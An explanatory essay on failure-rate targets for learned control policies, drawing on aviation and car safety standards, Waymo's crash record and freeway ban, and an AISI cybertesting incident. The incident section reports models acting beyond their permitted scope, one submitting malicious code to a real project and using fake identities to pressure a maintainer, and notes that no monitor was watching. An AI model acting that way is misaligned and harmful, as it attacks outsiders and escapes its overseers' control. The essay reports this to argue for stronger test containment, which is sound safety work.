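The legal text states this target in words, requiring a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines this as not anticipated in the total operational life of all aircraft of one type. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, one failure condition at exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour is expected to occur 0.06 times, which fits the definition. A hundred such conditions together are expected to occur 6 times, so even this standard allows some accidents.

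The rule for large aircraft, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, sets the probability target and also requires that no single failure, however rare, cause a catastrophic failure. In constrained learning terms, the rule combines a tiny limit on an average with a fixed requirement on the design.

Many learned policies with safety filters would fail the fixed rule. In Yun and colleagues' drone experiment, no episode was safe after they removed the filter, so a fault that disables the filter leads directly to a violation. A filter that silently stops working is also a significant hidden failure, and the aviation rule requires manufacturers to eliminate such failures where practical, or at least to shorten the time they stay hidden.

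Cars have a separate standard, ISO 26262, which doesn't require the "residual risk" left after safety measures are in place to be zero. It defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, meaning risk that society would judge unacceptable in the circumstances. Engineers classify each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. For the most demanding class, one of the standard's recommended targets for random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ per hour.

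### Why these targets don't transfer easily to a learned policy

Nobody can confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by testing alone. The 3/n rule would require three billion hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft flying continuously about 340 years. Manufacturers instead measure how often parts fail and calculate how the failures combine. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

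A neural network's mistakes usually come from what it has learned, not from wear, so a second copy will make the same mistake at the same moment. IEC 61508 addresses a similar problem in ordinary software. It sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, but relies on strict development and checking methods for design errors. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in cars, and a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers dangers that arise when every part is working, for example because the software misinterprets a scene.

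The FAA guidance exempts certain evacuation equipment from the general probability requirement because too many factors can lead to an evacuation to calculate the likelihood of each. The regulator instead accepts particular design features or specific reliability tests. Where developers of learned policies have no credible estimate of expected cost, they could also rely on such features or tests, for example by capping the robot's speed near a school.

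### What both sides can take from this

Defenders of ε-feasible policies can fairly say that no mature industry demands zero failures. Aircraft regulators' numerical limits are also approximate, since they depend on round figures such as 10% of accidents and 100 failure conditions. An engineer who insists on meeting the constraint threshold b to the second decimal place is therefore being stricter than those regulators.

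But the tolerated rates in these standards correspond to the threshold b, not to an excess over it. A limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour is a positive b, and an exactly feasible policy can have a rate as high as that limit. Adding ε = 0.001 per hour would make the allowed rate about a million times higher. The standards therefore give good support for a positive threshold but much less for a casually chosen tolerance around it.

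Safety engineers derive a tolerable failure rate from the consequences of failure, justify their assumptions and let others check the result. In many reinforcement learning papers, ε is instead the precision at which the algorithm stops. That may be small enough, but it isn't based on the harm a violation would cause. An operator can first decide how many harmful events are tolerable over the life of the fleet, then choose the constraint threshold b and the tolerance ε so that b + ε keeps the fleet within that limit.

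### Waymo's average and California's rules

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas. The same question about averages applies to its safety record, although that record is not a CMDP result. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo found that they had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is about 180 crashes instead of roughly 1,020, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. There were 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

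The human figure for all injuries is adjusted for crashes not reported to the police, so its exact size is uncertain. Still, a separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, also found that Waymo's robotaxis crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the study's rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

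On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. Another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo pointed out that the construction incident involved no collisions or injuries. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company then paused freeway rides in all its markets. It was the second such halt in California that year.

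The good average and the ban are compatible, partly because the ban concerns freeways and Waymo's human benchmark excludes them. The 82% figure therefore gives no direct evidence about freeways. Even an average that included freeways could be good despite a problem there. For example, a fleet might drive 10% of its miles on freeways and crash twice as often as humans there, but 82% less often on city streets. If human crash rates are the same on both kinds of road, the fleet still has 64% fewer crashes overall.

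If a car drives through a construction closure and hits no one only because no workers were in its path, it does not violate a constraint on injuries. A developer who wants a policy to respect closures has to define entering one as a separate cost with its own limit.

In imposing the ban, the regulator cited repeated incursions into construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions, so it had in effect allowed Waymo a few violations and a chance to fix the cause. A reasonable objection is that the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often, but it is hard to tell without comparable freeway data. To return, the company must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions, which it can't do by logging more safe miles on city streets.

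Waymo bases its claim to be safe enough on a safety case rather than on the crash average. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular version of the system poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo prepares it before releasing that version, then uses the crash statistics to check whether the process worked. This is close to the practice in aviation, though the ban shows that a safety case can have gaps too.

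### A test that reached outsiders

Developers often accept violations before deployment because they expect the test environment to contain them. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that one of its environments had failed to contain them. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave several language models a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, for a total of 122 runs. In ten of those runs, the models took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

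In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented the model from succeeding.

The rate for this model was high, at nine of 43 runs (about 21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This rate is weak evidence about ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safeguards that normally accompany released models. It was also unclear to AISI whether the model understood that its targets were real.

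This incident weakens the argument that only the final policy has to be safe, although, like the Waymo case, it was not a CMDP experiment. The argument assumes that a violation in testing affects nobody outside the test. Nobody had told the models not to use internet access in this way. A constraint can't limit an action that nobody measures, and no monitor was checking for such behaviour during the runs. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring caught it on 28 July.

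Some runs also resembled a constrained problem with no feasible policy. In these runs, a faulty task description led the model to treat the task as impossible within the permitted scope, although it was possible. This explains only part of the behaviour, because in other runs the model went outside the scope even though it had everything it needed. An evaluator should still check that the task has a permitted solution, just as an engineer checks for slack in the constraints before training.

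AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and worked on its monitoring. In its follow-up investigation (2026), it concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. This amounts to requiring a safety filter around the whole experiment that works from the first run, however often the policy inside it fails.

### Choosing for a thermostat, a drug pump and a car

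A single system usually needs more than one of the standards, because it has several costs with different consequences:

| System | Where an ε is acceptable | What needs a stricter limit | Where it can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Average energy use and comfort | Freezing pipes and dangerous heat | In the home |
| Drug-dosing system | Small departures from the ideal level within a safe range | Maximum dose on every run, and the risk of dangerous drug effects | In simulation first, then under supervision |
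| Vehicle | Energy use and ride comfort | Crash rates, closures and police instructions | In simulation and on closed roads first |

A home thermostat can use an ordinary primal-dual method. If the household allows an average of 20 kWh a day and the learner exceeds this by 0.2 kWh, the extra 73 kWh a year adds a little to the bill. The household pays for it and can lower the setting. Violations during learning mean a few cold evenings. The developer should still add a simple rule outside the learned policy that turns on the heating before the pipes freeze, because warmer temperatures later in the year can't make up for a burst pipe.

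A drug-dosing system needs to protect each patient. If the safety constraint on a pump that delivers insulin, which lowers blood sugar, were averaged over patients, good control in one could offset a dangerous low in another. The pump controls how much insulin it delivers, so a filter can enforce an absolute cap on the dose.

The developer of an insulin controller can't guarantee that blood sugar will never fall too low, because it also depends on food, exercise and illness. A chance constraint, which limits the probability of a violation, is more realistic, but the limit has to suit the number of patients. At a risk of one dangerous low per 10,000 patient-days, 50,000 patients would have about 1,800 a year. Clinicians would have to decide whether that is acceptable compared with existing treatment.

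An algorithm that learns on patients needs a safe baseline policy. The patient's established treatment is a better choice than switching the pump off, since too little insulin is also dangerous. A method like S-OPS could choose randomly between that treatment and a new policy and keep the expected harm within the limit, but a patient assigned the new policy would face its full risk. The developer should therefore run every dose through a safety filter and test each new policy on existing records before any patient receives it.

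A self-driving car is the hardest case because it runs millions of times among people who haven't agreed to the risk. No policy can guarantee that nobody will ever hit the car, so its crash limit must be a small positive rate. The developer should aim below that rate to leave room for estimation error, and should set separate limits for pedestrians, cyclists and each type of road.

A car must obey road closures and police instructions on every run, so it needs a filter that stops or reroutes it. The filter may misread a scene, so the developer also has to measure how often that happens and plan a response, such as having a remote operator take over. The developer needs new safety evidence before releasing each version. A vehicle that has driven safely on city streets for years would still start on the freeway with a trained specialist inside, as Waymo plans to do while its ban lasts.
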